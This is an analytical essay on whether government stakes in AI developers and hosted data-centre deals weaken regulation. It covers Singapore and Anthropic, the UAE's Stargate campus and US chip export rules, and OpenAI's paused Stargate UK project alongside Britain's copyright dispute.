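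Officials may also hope to work for the firm. OpenAI hired George Osborne nine years after he left the British Treasury, too late for the job to have influenced him there. Rishi Sunak, who set up Britain's AI Safety Institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025, fifteen months after leaving office. Neither man is known to have favoured his future employer while in government. Any effect would be on officials who see these appointments and think about their own careers, and it would be very hard to detect.

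Local partner companies come closest to Hirschman's domestic groups. SAP sells OpenAI's models to German public offices, so a rule that made those models harder to sell would cost it business. In July 2025, its chief executive, Christian Klein, urged the EU to revise its AI rules. SAP announced OpenAI for Germany two months later, so the partnership may have given SAP another reason to lobby, but it did not start the lobbying. In Abu Dhabi, the local partner, G42, has a subsidiary that is spreading OpenAI's products through the Emirates. G42 barely needs to lobby, because it helped found MGX and Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both.

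### When a stake is large enough to stop a government

A government that weighs only its own gains and losses will act against a firm when

*B* > *rL*,

where *B* is the benefit of acting, *L* is the size of its stake and *r* is the chance that acting will cost it the stake. Suppose, as an illustration, that an investigation would bring a country benefits worth 200 million and that its stake is worth 1 billion. If officials see a 10% risk of losing the stake, the expected loss is 100 million and they investigate. At a 30% risk, the expected loss is 300 million and they leave the firm alone. They change their minds at 20%.

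The risk *r* includes only the extra danger that comes from acting. If a campus has a 25% chance of closing anyway and a 35% chance if the government fines its tenant, *r* is 10 percentage points. A firm can benefit if officials confuse these numbers. Vague talk about "investor confidence" may also help the firm, because a minister who cannot tell whether *r* is 10 points or 30 may decide not to impose the fine.

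The rule assumes that a government either keeps its whole stake or loses all of it. That fits a campus better than shares, which can lose part of their value. Suppose Singapore fined Anthropic $100 million. As a 1% shareholder, GIC would bear about $1 million of the cost, while the state would collect the whole fine. For GIC to lose $200 million, Singapore would have to reduce Anthropic's value by $20 billion, and few small countries could do that. A shareholding worth $15 billion may therefore deter a government less than a much smaller project that the firm could cancel on its own.

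A government's shares in an AI firm matter more when other countries might copy its decisions or when its own market is big. If Singapore published a strict safety rule that the EU and Japan then copied, Anthropic's value might fall enough for GIC to notice. Shares in a listed company are easier to sell than a data centre, so a government could sell them if it wanted to make decisions without a financial interest in the firm, although early investors often have to wait some months after a listing before selling.

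MGX has invested in three competing developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. If a regulator penalized OpenAI and some of its customers moved to Anthropic, MGX would lose on one holding and gain on another. A rule that delayed every developer's new models could reduce the value of all three. Holding stakes in several rivals therefore gives Abu Dhabi less reason to protect any one of them and more reason to oppose regulation of the whole industry.

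The rule also assumes that whoever decides gives full weight to both *B* and *L*. A minister who cares mainly about a campus will act less often than the rule predicts, and an independent regulator who does not care about it will act more often.

### Twenty states and one enforcer

Governments are more likely to hold back when the benefits of acting go mostly to other countries. Suppose, again as an illustration, that any one of 20 states could force a developer to fix a dangerous flaw in its model, and that the fix would be worth 50 million to each of them. If the state that acted could expect to lose 60 million of its stake, none would act, even though the fix would be worth 1 billion to the 20 states together.

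Each government in this example makes a reasonable decision, and none needs to be corrupt or captive. Even a modest stake can be enough, because the 50 million each state gains is such a small part of the total.

The problem is worst for benefits that cross borders, such as a safer model that the developer then releases everywhere. It is much smaller for fines, which the state imposing them can keep. Partner governments with stakes might therefore go on fining firms over local privacy breaches while leaving global safety problems to others. Counting their enforcement actions would not show which kind of problem they were acting on.

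A few changes to the example would solve the problem. If one state received a tenth of the benefit, it would gain 100 million and act alone, and the other states would benefit too. If ten of the states gave their powers to a common regulator, the regulator would take into account the 500 million benefit to all ten. This is one reason the European Commission matters so much as a check. The other 19 states could also pay the enforcer to act. The enforcer would need at least 10 million more to break even, or about 530,000 from each. But every state would prefer the others to pay, and governments have no established way to compensate each other for lost data centres.

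### When a stake leads to more oversight

A stake in a firm could also make a government stricter. A shareholder loses money if a reckless product launch ends in lawsuits, a ban or a disaster, and a host is embarrassed if the campus it subsidized is caught up in a scandal. Both have reason to want competent oversight, and their investment may give them better information about the firm. Emanuel said that Anthropic's emphasis on developing AI responsibly was one of the things that strengthened GIC's confidence in it. Investors often praise companies whose shares they own, so this is weak evidence that GIC would press for caution if caution became expensive.

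In a 1978 essay criticizing his own book, Hirschman doubted that influence ran in only one direction. He argued that a dominant country has many other concerns, while the dependent one thinks about the relationship constantly and works harder to change it. A small state with a large AI campus may likewise employ more people who understand its tenant's business than a state without one.

A state fund that wants more caution from a developer can ask for it privately, vote for it or make it a condition of new investment. In 2024, Norway's sovereign wealth fund voted for a shareholder proposal asking Apple to report on its use of AI. The proposal failed, even though no founder holds a majority of Apple's votes. At Anthropic and SpaceX, outside shareholders could not win such a vote without the founders' support.

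Attaching conditions to new investment looks more promising, but mainly while a developer needs the money. Anthropic raised about $81.3 billion in its listing and can now manage without any single state fund. OpenAI is in a weaker position. SmartAsset reports that OpenAI had raised about $11 billion by early November in a round that could reach $20 billion, after earlier hoping for at least $30 billion. A fund considering that round could ask for independent safety tests or advance warning of dangerous capabilities, though none has publicly done so.

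A shareholder's interest in oversight is also limited to risks that would reduce the firm's value, such as stolen models or an accident that leads to a ban. If a developer makes more money by overcharging schools in other countries, driving out competitors or collecting more personal data than it should, a state fund that owns shares in it gains too. Even a shareholder that presses hard for safety may therefore be a poor check on the firm's market power.

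Governments may invest in firms they already like, so the best way to tell whether a stake does more to make regulators lenient or to increase their demand for oversight is to compare how one government treats different developers. If GIC's investment made Singapore more lenient, its regulators should respond more gently to Anthropic's conduct after 2025 than to similar conduct by a rival in which Singapore had no stake. If ownership increased the demand for oversight, they should ask Anthropic for more tests, audits and incident reports than they ask of the rival.

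Government records would help explain such a difference. Emails in which a finance ministry asked a regulator to drop a case would support the co-optation argument, and a fund's letter demanding outside safety tests would count against it. It would also matter whether the regulator published what it learned, since a government protecting its investment might get a flaw fixed without telling anyone else.

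## The Gulf campuses and the host's leverage

The United Arab Emirates appears to have committed more money to a partnership with OpenAI than any other host. The Emirati company G42 is paying for data-centre buildings outside Abu Dhabi, state utilities are adding power stations, and OpenAI will be the first tenant. Much of the theory about host governments and foreign firms comes from the oil industry, where the foreign company usually paid for the wells and pipelines, and the host gained power over the company once that money was spent. In Abu Dhabi the host is spending the money, so the advantage may pass to OpenAI, or to the US government, which decides whether new chips can enter the country.

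### Who owns what at Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE is a planned cluster of chips that would draw one gigawatt of electricity. It is the first phase of the UAE-US AI Campus, a plan for up to five gigawatts of data centres on about 26 square kilometres near Abu Dhabi. Andrea Zanon, a business adviser, points out in The National that everything after Stargate UAE exists only on paper. At full load, Stargate UAE alone would use almost three times as much electricity as all the Emirates' data centres used in 2025.

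G42 leads the project through its subsidiary Khazna, which is constructing the buildings. G42 is also paying for them, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*. OpenAI and Oracle will operate the cluster and Nvidia will supply its GB300 systems, according to *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), an announcement on Emirati president Mohamed bin Zayed's website. Cisco is providing network equipment, and SoftBank is also a partner.

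Khazna and the Americans both expect to run the site, but they probably mean different jobs. In Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026), Khazna's chief commercial officer, Greg Jasmin, insists that its own staff operate its data centres. Its staff presumably handle the power, cooling and building, while OpenAI and Oracle manage the computers and what runs on them. If so, Khazna, an Emirati company, could switch off the electricity, but that would not give it OpenAI's model.

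The table sets out this division. "Not stated" means that the partners' announcements do not settle the point.

| Part of the site | Owner | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Not stated | Not stated |
| Buildings | G42, through Khazna | Khazna |
| Power supply | Mainly Emirati state companies | The same companies |
| Chips | Not stated; Nvidia supplies them | OpenAI and Oracle |
| Models | OpenAI | OpenAI |

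Who owns the chips matters because they cost more than everything else on the site. G42 and Oracle both have permission to import them, so either could own them.

OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes the cluster's users very broadly, citing a 2,000-mile radius that includes up to half the world's population. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. Neither statement reserves any capacity for the Emirates. By contrast, in an announcement quoted by Yew and colleagues, OpenAI said it would work to give local start-ups and researchers priority access to its Norwegian site. If demand ever exceeds the Emirati cluster's capacity, the Emirates' access will depend on a contract that the partners have not published.

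In return for the campus, the Emirates also agreed to cut their AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's American data centres, according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). OpenAI's announcement also mentions an Emirati pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, but that pledge came earlier and includes energy and manufacturing, so it was not made in return for the campus. Yousef Al Otaiba, the Emirati ambassador in Washington, said in May 2026 that a trillion dollars had already been invested. At an even pace over ten years, the pledge would have produced well under $200 billion by then, so he was probably counting older investments too.

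### The first 200 megawatts

The partners plan to switch on the first 200 megawatts in 2026. Within about a year of the announcement, Khazna had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings and begun installing equipment. The first chips had reached the country by May. In January, Cabral reported in *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* that the Emirati state fund Mubadala expected the first phase to be complete by the third quarter. By September the target was the end of the year.

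After American and Israeli air strikes on Iran in February, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted six months later. In April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target, with a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which houses American troops and which Iran has also attacked.

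Reuters' sources said the Emirates were reconsidering the campus as a result. Four of them expected the government to spread the five gigawatts across sites around the country. Officials were considering underground buildings, air defences, and chambers inside mountains for military data. Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a decision. G42 replied that work was going ahead as planned, and Jasmin had said in August that the war had not delayed delivery. These accounts are compatible, since the sources expected the first phase to continue with extra protection and the larger changes to affect later phases.

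Dispersal would make the campus more expensive and less useful for training. Zanon notes that every extra site needs its own grid connection, backup power and cooling, and that large training runs work best when the chips are close together. Smaller sites suit inference better. They might also be easier to rent to several companies, which would leave the Emirates less exposed to any one tenant.

Reports of the project's cost differ. Omar Al Olama, the Emirati AI minister, said in January that it would cost more than $30 billion, up from about $20 billion the previous spring. Cabral applied his figure to the whole five-gigawatt campus, while Reuters gives $30 billion for the first gigawatt alone. The Reuters version is much more plausible if the figure includes chips, because $30 billion then looks low even for one gigawatt. Jensen Huang of Nvidia told investors in August 2025 that a one-gigawatt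 AI data centre costs $50–60 billion, including about $35 billion for Nvidia.

Reports also differ on the size of the first phase. Zawya (2026) gives 500 megawatts, most others give 200, and some use "first phase" to mean the full gigawatt. Khazna's two 100-megawatt buildings support the 200-megawatt figure for what will open first.

### ADNOC's agreement with OpenAI

ADNOC, the state oil company, signed one of November's four Abu Dhabi agreements with OpenAI. Gulf News' *ADNOC tasks OpenAI agents with valuing every oil barrel* describes a multi-year partnership that also includes G42. ADNOC will first use OpenAI Frontier, a platform for coordinating AI agents, to plan the development of whole oil fields. Its engineers and economists now do their studies one after another. They hope to combine these studies in the new system and produce a plan in hours instead of months. A second set of agents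 will estimate the value of oil still underground, using forecasts of demand, prices and refining margins.

The models will run on chips inside the Emirates, and ADNOC's experts will keep oversight of consequential decisions, according to a company statement in The Tribune's *ADNOC signs landmark partnership with OpenAI and G42*. ADNOC had already given ChatGPT Enterprise to more than 40,000 employees.

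Losing OpenAI would hurt ADNOC, but the company would keep its knowledge of its own oil fields. It has a separate system, ENERGYai, built on a 70-billion-parameter model trained on more than 50 years of company data. OpenAI's platform will connect that knowledge to decisions about spending, refining and sales. If ADNOC's planners reorganise their work around the platform, going back to separate studies would be slow. Oil pays for much of what the Emirati state does, so a disruption at ADNOC would matter more to the country's rulers than one in schools or permit offices.

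### Chips with an expiry date

The Emirates cannot fill the campus with advanced American chips unless Washington approves their export. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved sales to G42 and its Saudi rival, Humain. Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) reports that each could buy computing power equivalent to 35,000 GB300 processors if it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Even if each processor used four kilowatts, including cooling, G42's share would draw only 140 megawatts, which is not enough to fill the campus's first two buildings.

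G42 promised to manage its chips under a compliance system called the Regulated Technology Environment. G42 says the system is approved under Commerce Department guidelines, according to AI Spectrum India's *G42 receives U.S. approval for advanced AI chip exports*. American officials therefore influence how an Emirati company runs its data centres as well as how many chips it can buy.

The department relaxed the rules considerably on 10 July 2026. According to its notice in the Federal Register (2026), the Emirati government and approved companies can now receive advanced chips without applying for a licence each time. The department moved the Emirates into a group made up mainly of close American allies. The Jerusalem Post reports that it did so to recognise Emirati support for American security interests, including Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran.

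Government agencies, including the defence ministry, received approval, but state-owned corporations did not, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS upgrades UAE export control status* (2026). ADNOC, a state-owned corporation, can rent computing power from an approved company but would need a licence to import the same chips itself.

Eight American technology companies also received approval: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*. The only Emirati companies with approval are G42 and its subsidiary Core42. Their approval ends on 6 April 2027 unless they move their headquarters to the United States or successfully reapply, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE*. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments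 to the UAE* (2026) quotes the condition that the two must "become U.S. companies", but gives the deadline as 10 April.

This is a striking request because Sheikh Tahnoon, the national security adviser who controls G42, is the president's brother. Host governments have often made foreign investors set up local companies, but here a foreign government wants the host's own company to become foreign. The department may extend the deadline or accept a new application, so G42 could stay Emirati and keep its access. If talks fail, OpenAI and Oracle will still have permission to bring chips into G42's buildings, but G42 will not.

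### "We are not hedging"

At a technology conference on 9 May 2026, Al Otaiba said of the Emirates' position, "We are not hedging. We are not diversifying away", according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026).

As ambassador, Al Otaiba would have said this whether or not it was true. He was reassuring American officials, who had long worried that chips sent to the Emirates might end up helping China, and who made those chips much easier to import two months later. His statement is good evidence of what the Emirates wanted Washington to believe, but weak evidence of what they would do if Washington stopped supplying them.

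The Emirates made a real concession by agreeing to cut AI ties with China. They have also kept developing their own models, including Jais and K2 Think, and Al Olama says they want to help other countries build "sovereign" models too. G42 works with several American chip makers besides Nvidia, and the state-backed fund MGX owns shares in three competing developers. The Emirates are therefore diversifying among American companies while relying heavily on the United States.

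A buyer that says it will not look elsewhere gives its supplier less reason to offer good terms. The Emirates may still have judged the deal worthwhile, because no other country could have sold them the same quantity of leading chips.

### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia has a similar project with different partners. Its sovereign wealth fund, PIF, created Humain in May 2025 to build AI infrastructure and models. Nvidia and Humain then agreed on data centres of up to 500 megawatts over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300 processors, according to UA.News' *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026). In November 2025 Humain and xAI announced plans for a 500-megawatt site in the kingdom. Humain would also own part of xAI, its tenant, through its investment in the company.

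Qatar started later. Its sovereign fund set up an AI company called Qai, which announced a $20 billion infrastructure venture with the Canadian investor Brookfield in December 2025. The companies did not name a frontier developer as a tenant. Qatar's fund owns shares in Anthropic, but that does not oblige Anthropic to rent data-center capacity in Qatar.

| | United Arab Emirates | Saudi Arabia | Qatar |
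|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | G42 | Humain, which belongs to PIF | Qai, which belongs to the state fund, with Brookfield |
| Frontier developer as tenant | OpenAI | xAI, planned | None at the announcement |
| Main chip supplier | Nvidia | Nvidia | Not stated |

In all three countries, a state fund or a member of the ruling family backs the company that will own the site, and all three would need American permission to fill it with the best American chips. Qatar is the least exposed to a single developer, but it also has no anchor tenant to share the risk of building.

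### Vernon's obsolescing bargain

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon explained why foreign mining and oil companies so often lost their favourable terms. Before a company invests, it has money and skills that the host lacks, and it can go elsewhere. Nobody knows whether the project will succeed, so the host offers low taxes and long-term rights. If the project succeeds, the risk has passed, local people have learned the business, and the company cannot take its mine or wells home. The host can then demand a larger share, and the original bargain becomes obsolete.

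Saudi oil followed this course. Standard Oil of California won its concession in 1933, when it was unclear whether the kingdom had oil in commercial quantities, and found them in 1938. The Saudi government secured half of the profits in 1950, bought a quarter of Aramco in 1973 and owned all of it by 1980. The government could take over once the wells were working and enough people knew how to run them, because the oil was already in its territory and it didn't need new drilling technology.

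The theory works less well when a company keeps bringing in new technology. In a 1987 study of foreign manufacturers in developing countries, the political scientist Stephen Kobrin found that companies in fast-changing industries did not lose bargaining power the way mining companies had, because their hosts still needed the next product. AI is more like those industries than like oil, since a host that seized today's chips and models would soon have an outdated service.

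### Oil concessions and the four meanings of sovereignty

The companies that held oil concessions worked hard to delay the shift Vernon described. A concession usually gave one company exclusive rights over a large area, so a foreign business controlled part of the host's territory. Yew and colleagues recount how companies used local names to soften the appearance of foreign control, and quote a historian's remark that the only Iraqi thing about the Iraq Petroleum Company was where the oil was.

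When disputes over production, labour and profits kept breaking out in Iran, the company now called BP responded with complicated formulas for the royalties it owed the government. Yew and colleagues draw on the historian Katayoun Shafiee, who argues that these formulas made compromise possible but also kept some questions out of the talks. Iranian negotiators could argue about their percentage without ever discussing who should control the oil. Talks about megawatts and numbers of chips could narrow the discussion in a similar way. A government might win a bigger allocation but never settle who gets the capacity in a shortage.

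Yew and colleagues also use the political scientist Stephen Krasner's distinction between four meanings of sovereignty. The distinction is useful because a campus can increase one kind of sovereignty and reduce another. Interdependence sovereignty is control over what crosses the border. ADNOC gains some of this when it processes its oil data at home, though Washington still controls the flow of chips into the country. Domestic sovereignty is effective authority inside the country. The Emirates have plenty of it and have used it to provide land and power quickly.

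Westphalian sovereignty means keeping outside powers out of a country's own decisions. The Emirates have given up some of it, since American conditions now affect their dealings with China, G42's security practices and even its nationality. They have gained international legal sovereignty, which is recognition by other states. The export rules now group them with close American allies, and their campus has both countries' names on it. A small state with dangerous neighbours could reasonably value that recognition more than freedom from American conditions.

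Yew and colleagues admit that oil companies had to go where the oil was, whereas AI companies say that a country can "grow" AI anywhere. Yew and colleagues also answer the objection that AI companies are suppliers rather than buyers, arguing that describing the companies this way can hide what they take in return. This reply fits the Gulf better than most places, because a developer that rents a gigawatt of capacity there is buying scarce electricity. But the developer can also buy electricity in many other countries, whereas Standard Oil could get Saudi oil only from Saudi Arabia.

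### When the host has sunk the capital

Vernon's argument depends on who has money tied up in the project. If a foreign company owned the Abu Dhabi buildings and power stations, it would become more vulnerable as it spent more. But G42 is paying for the buildings and Emirati state companies for much of the power, and neither can take its investment elsewhere. OpenAI is a tenant, so it can leave when its lease ends and can use that threat to bargain before then.

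Chips complicate this because they lose value quickly. Suppose a campus costs 30 billion, with 60% spent on chips and the rest on buildings and power. This split is reasonable, since Huang's figures imply a chip share of roughly 60–70%. If the owner writes off the chips evenly over five years, their book value falls by 3.6 billion a year. The example ignores the slower ageing of the buildings and power.

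| Years after opening | Value of chips (billions) | Buildings and power (billions) | Total (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.0 | 12.0 | 30.0 |
| 1 | 14.4 | 12.0 | 26.4 |
| 3 | 7.2 | 12.0 | 19.2 |
| 5 | 0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |

After three years, the chips are worth 7.2 billion. If OpenAI or Oracle owns them, that is all the company still has at risk on the site, and after five years it has nothing at risk, while the host still has its 12 billion there. The American company would then become less vulnerable to the host over time, which reverses Vernon's bargain. If G42 owns the chips as well, the host has the full 30 billion at risk at the start and 19.2 billion after three years.

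Keeping the campus at the frontier would take another 18 billion worth of chips every five years or so, and each new set would need its own American licence. Washington could therefore set new conditions at every replacement, long after the campus is built. The first replacement would come around 2031, under a different American president. G42 faces an earlier test in April 2027, when most of its planned gigawatt will still need its first chips.

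The Emirates should worry more about losing American permission to buy new chips than about losing OpenAI. Google or Microsoft could replace OpenAI as a tenant, but only the Commerce Department can grant the permission. As a hypothetical example, suppose the buildings and power would be worth 12 billion after five years if OpenAI stayed. If OpenAI left and another American company took over the site at 90% of the rent, they would be worth about 10.8 billion, and the host would lose 1.2 billion. Suppose instead that Washington refused permission for new chips, no frontier developer wanted the site, and the owner could recover only 3 billion by using it for something else. The host would then lose 9 billion.

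The host could not escape this position by seizing the site, either. When Iran and Saudi Arabia took control of their oil, they gained a resource that would last for decades. A government that seized an AI data centre would get ageing chips and probably no right to run the model on them. It would also have to expect American retaliation. In June 2026, Washington made Anthropic withdraw two models worldwide with only a letter.

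A long lease would protect the host if OpenAI threatened to leave. If OpenAI has to pay for 15 years whether or not it uses the buildings, it cannot use the threat of leaving after five as leverage. Khazna says it has leased almost all of the roughly 700 megawatts it expects to have running in the Emirates by late 2027, which suggests strong demand. The length of the Stargate lease is not public, and it is unclear whether OpenAI would still owe rent if a change in American law stopped it from using the site.

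### What the Gulf has that developers want

The Emirates can offer electricity much sooner than many competing locations. Zanon reports that American projects with a combined capacity of about 2,300 gigawatts are waiting for grid connections, which can take years for a new AI campus. In the Emirates, state-backed companies plan the power stations, the transmission lines and much of the demand together. Two of them are building a one-gigawatt gas plant at Al Dhafra specifically for data centres, with $980 million in financing. A separate $6.1 billion project, due in 2027, combines 5.2 gigawatts of solar panels with enough batteries to supply one gigawatt around the clock.

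This gives the host more leverage over OpenAI than the depreciation example suggests. A tenant needs another site before it can leave, and a developer without enough computing power to serve its customers would lose a great deal by waiting three years for a grid connection in Texas. Once Stargate UAE is serving millions of people, an interruption would also hurt OpenAI immediately.

War has weakened the Emirates' claim to be a safe place to build. Air defences and underground halls add to the cost, which the host will probably pay if the tenant can find safer sites elsewhere. The war has also made the Emirates more dependent on American military protection, although it let them offer Washington help against Iran in return. That help did more for their chip supply than any promise about AI that they are known to have made in 2026.

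The Gulf's other advantage is money. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, mentions reports that funds in the region were discussing investing in OpenAI's current financing round. The reports appeared within a day of the four agreements in Abu Dhabi. The timing does not prove that either the investment or the agreements depended on the other, but OpenAI had an obvious reason to please its hosts that week.

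In July 2025 WIRED reported on a message in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told staff that the company would seek investment from the Emirates and Qatar. He estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest and thought it would be hard to stay at the frontier without some of it. He conceded that such investors would gain "soft power", because a company hoping for their money in a later round would find it harder to refuse their requests. He planned to see how much Anthropic could raise without agreeing to anything else.

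Amodei had an incentive to play this danger down, so his admission deserves some weight. But it was a prediction, and there is no public evidence that an investor later used that influence on Anthropic. He also distinguished taking Gulf money from building large training clusters in the region, which he opposed because he feared that authoritarian governments would gain control over part of the AI supply chain. In his view, a campus gives the host more power than a shareholding does. Judging by the chip rules, he seems to have underestimated how much of that power Washington could keep.

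### Who has leverage over whom

Each side's leverage depends on what it can withhold and when the other side needs it. The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence available in November 2026.

| Who has leverage | Over whom | What it can withhold | How strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | Emirates | Chips, and military protection | Very strong, and renewed with each generation of chips |
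| Emirates | US government | Military cooperation, investment, distance from China | Moderate, and greater during a regional war |
| OpenAI | Emirates | Its tenancy and its models | Moderate; weaker if other companies want the site |
| Emirates | OpenAI | Power, sites and new investment | Fairly strong while OpenAI is short of money and electricity |

OpenAI and the Emirates are more evenly matched than either the oil analogy or the depreciation example suggests. Each can hurt the other, but each would eventually find a replacement. The Emirates have a much weaker position with Washington, because they have tied tens of billions of dollars to a supply of chips that the US government can stop. This supports the co-optation argument's claim about dependence, though the US government benefits more than OpenAI, as Schaake predicted.

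The Emirates were never likely to regulate AI companies strictly, so the world loses little oversight if they hold back. Sheikh Tahnoon, whose fund owns shares in OpenAI, also controls the company's landlord and chairs Abu Dhabi's AI council. This relationship may be closer to what Selznick called informal co-optation, in which an organization shares real power with outsiders, than to a supplier capturing a government. If so, OpenAI's users elsewhere have the most reason to worry, because they cannot see what the company might concede to keep its electricity supply and investors.

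## Investment as pressure on regulation in Britain and Europe

In Abu Dhabi, the host has already paid for much of the campus, so OpenAI may one day gain from threatening to leave. In Britain, OpenAI had built nothing when it paused its Stargate UK project in April 2026 and named regulation as one of its reasons. Even a planned investment can put pressure on a government, because ministers have usually taken credit for it.

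### How a promise becomes pressure

When a firm announces a planned investment, ministers present it as proof that their policies work, and may designate a site for it or promise help with planning and electricity. The firm has still spent very little. If the government is also deciding on a rule that affects the firm, the firm can delay the project and say that a more favourable rule would help. Ministers then face headlines about a lost investment, though the firm has lost almost nothing. Vernon thought a foreign investor had the most bargaining power before it committed its capital, and a firm that never starts building can keep that power for as long as the government wants the project.

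A firm uses a delay as pressure if it delays a project, or chooses how to explain the delay, in the hope of changing a rule. If it would have delayed whatever the government did about the rule, the delay is an ordinary change of plan. Outsiders can seldom see a firm's motives, but they can check whether the rule affects the project's costs, whether the firm made similar cuts in countries without that rule, and whether it went ahead once the rule changed.

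Delaying a project to influence a rule pays when

*qv* > *d*,

where *v* is what the rule is worth to the firm, *q* is how much the delay raises the chance of getting it, and *d* is what the delay costs. Suppose a rule is worth 400 million to a firm and a delay makes it 5 percentage points more likely. The delay is then worth 20 million. If it would cost the firm 50 million in lost business, the firm should build. But if the project would lose money at today's electricity prices, waiting saves money, and the firm can blame the rule for free.

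Pausing a project can therefore be an ordinary change of plan and still put pressure on a government. A government that gives way and changes its rule may gain nothing, because the project would still lose money under the new one.

### What OpenAI promised Britain

OpenAI and Britain's technology department signed their first agreement in July 2025. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), they would look for uses of OpenAI's models in public services and might share more technical information with the AI Security Institute. They might also explore a role for OpenAI in AI Growth Zones, areas where the government offers data-centre developers help with planning and power. The memorandum is voluntary, has no legal force and leaves future procurement decisions open.

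Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* raised the concern that regulators who came to depend on OpenAI's tools would favour the company in policy decisions. It also noted that Britain could still accept an offer from Anthropic.

The building plan followed on 16 September, during President Trump's state visit. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) describes a partnership with Nvidia and Nscale, a British data-centre company founded the year before. OpenAI's models would run on British servers for customers such as banks, public services and national security bodies. The sites would include Cobalt Park, near Newcastle, in a new AI Growth Zone. OpenAI said it would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 Nvidia chips in early 2026 and perhaps 31,000 over time. It had therefore promised only to consider renting the capacity, which is what "offtake" means here.

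The announcement of another project that day used much firmer wording. Nscale said that it and Microsoft had "entered a commitment" for a 23,040-chip supercomputer at Loughton in Essex.

The government counted both projects in a £31 billion package of American technology investment. In a statement that Nvidia published, Keir Starmer, then prime minister, called the announcements "a decisive step" towards making Britain a world leader in AI. His technology department later admitted that it was not actively auditing the companies' commitments, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI apparently never visited the site of its flagship UK AI project* (2026), citing Guardian investigations. Ministers had tied their reputation to a plan that OpenAI could drop without breaking a contract.

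### The pause and what followed

Politico first reported OpenAI's pause of Stargate UK on 8 April 2026, according to Knobloch's *High energy costs and regulations*. OpenAI confirmed it the next day. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) reports that the company promised to go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment.

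OpenAI also told Politico that predictable rules, including those on copyright, were central to its investment decisions. Verdict's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK over regulation and energy costs* reports that OpenAI had not gone ahead with leasing the 8,000 chips. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* found that nobody had applied for planning permission or begun construction for the project at Cobalt Park.

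Little has happened with Stargate UK since. In July the Guardian reported that OpenAI had apparently never visited a key site before announcing the project. By then Nscale had invested €695 million in Portugal to supply a Microsoft campus there with 66,000 newer Nvidia chips. Nscale, Nvidia and the telecoms company BT were going ahead with a smaller British project, with up to 14 megawatts planned at three existing BT sites.

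The firmer Microsoft deal failed too. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Reportedly Pulls the Plug on UK Supercomputer Unveiled During Trump's Visit* relays a report that Microsoft terminated its Loughton contract in the autumn of 2026. Microsoft gave no public reason, but grid officials had warned Nscale that the site might not get electricity until the 2030s. OpenAI still said it was exploring Stargate UK.

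### The copyright dispute

AI developers copy enormous numbers of books, songs, pictures and articles to train their models. British law lets researchers copy works for non-commercial data analysis, but a company that trains a commercial model in Britain generally needs permission. In December 2024, before it had any agreement with OpenAI, the government asked the public about four options: leave the law unchanged, require a licence in every case, allow commercial training freely, or allow it unless the owner of a work opted out (DLA Piper, 2026). The government preferred the opt-out.

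Musicians led the opposition to the plan. Paul McCartney, Elton John and Dua Lipa campaigned against it, and more than 1,000 musicians released a silent album in protest in February 2025. OpenAI and Google, by contrast, wanted looser rules than the government had proposed. Politico reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had said opt-outs were hard to implement and had asked for a broad exception.

The dispute then held up a data bill as the two houses of Parliament sent it back and forth. In the compromise that let it pass, the government agreed to publish an economic assessment of the four options and a report on AI training by 18 March 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal on copyright*.

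Of the 10,112 people and organisations that replied to the consultation through the online survey, 88% wanted licences in all cases and 3% supported the government's opt-out plan, according to News Anyway's *Cambridge report finds UK creatives want AI firms forced to disclose training* (2026). People with a strong interest choose to answer such surveys, so the figures measure the strength of the campaign better than public opinion. On 18 March, three weeks before OpenAI's pause became public, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the government "no longer has a preferred option", as Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* reported.

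| Date | Stargate UK | Copyright and AI training |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | | Government proposes an exception with an opt-out |
| June 2025 | | Data bill becomes law with a duty to report on AI training |
| July 2025 | OpenAI signs the memorandum | |
| September 2025 | OpenAI announces the project | |
| December 2025 | | Government publishes the survey results |
| 18 March 2026 | | Government drops its preference for the opt-out |
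| 8–9 April 2026 | News of the pause; OpenAI confirms it | |
| August 2026 | | Government says a review announced in March will look at best practice on transparency |
| October 2026 | OpenAI is still "exploring" the project | Andy Burnham's new government has set no clear policy |
| December 2026 | | Government has still not ruled out a commercial exception |

The order of events is the reverse of what we would expect if the co-optation argument were right. Ministers sided with the developers seven months before they signed anything with OpenAI, and abandoned that position after they had both the memorandum and the promise of a data centre. They did not bring the opt-out back in the months after the pause.

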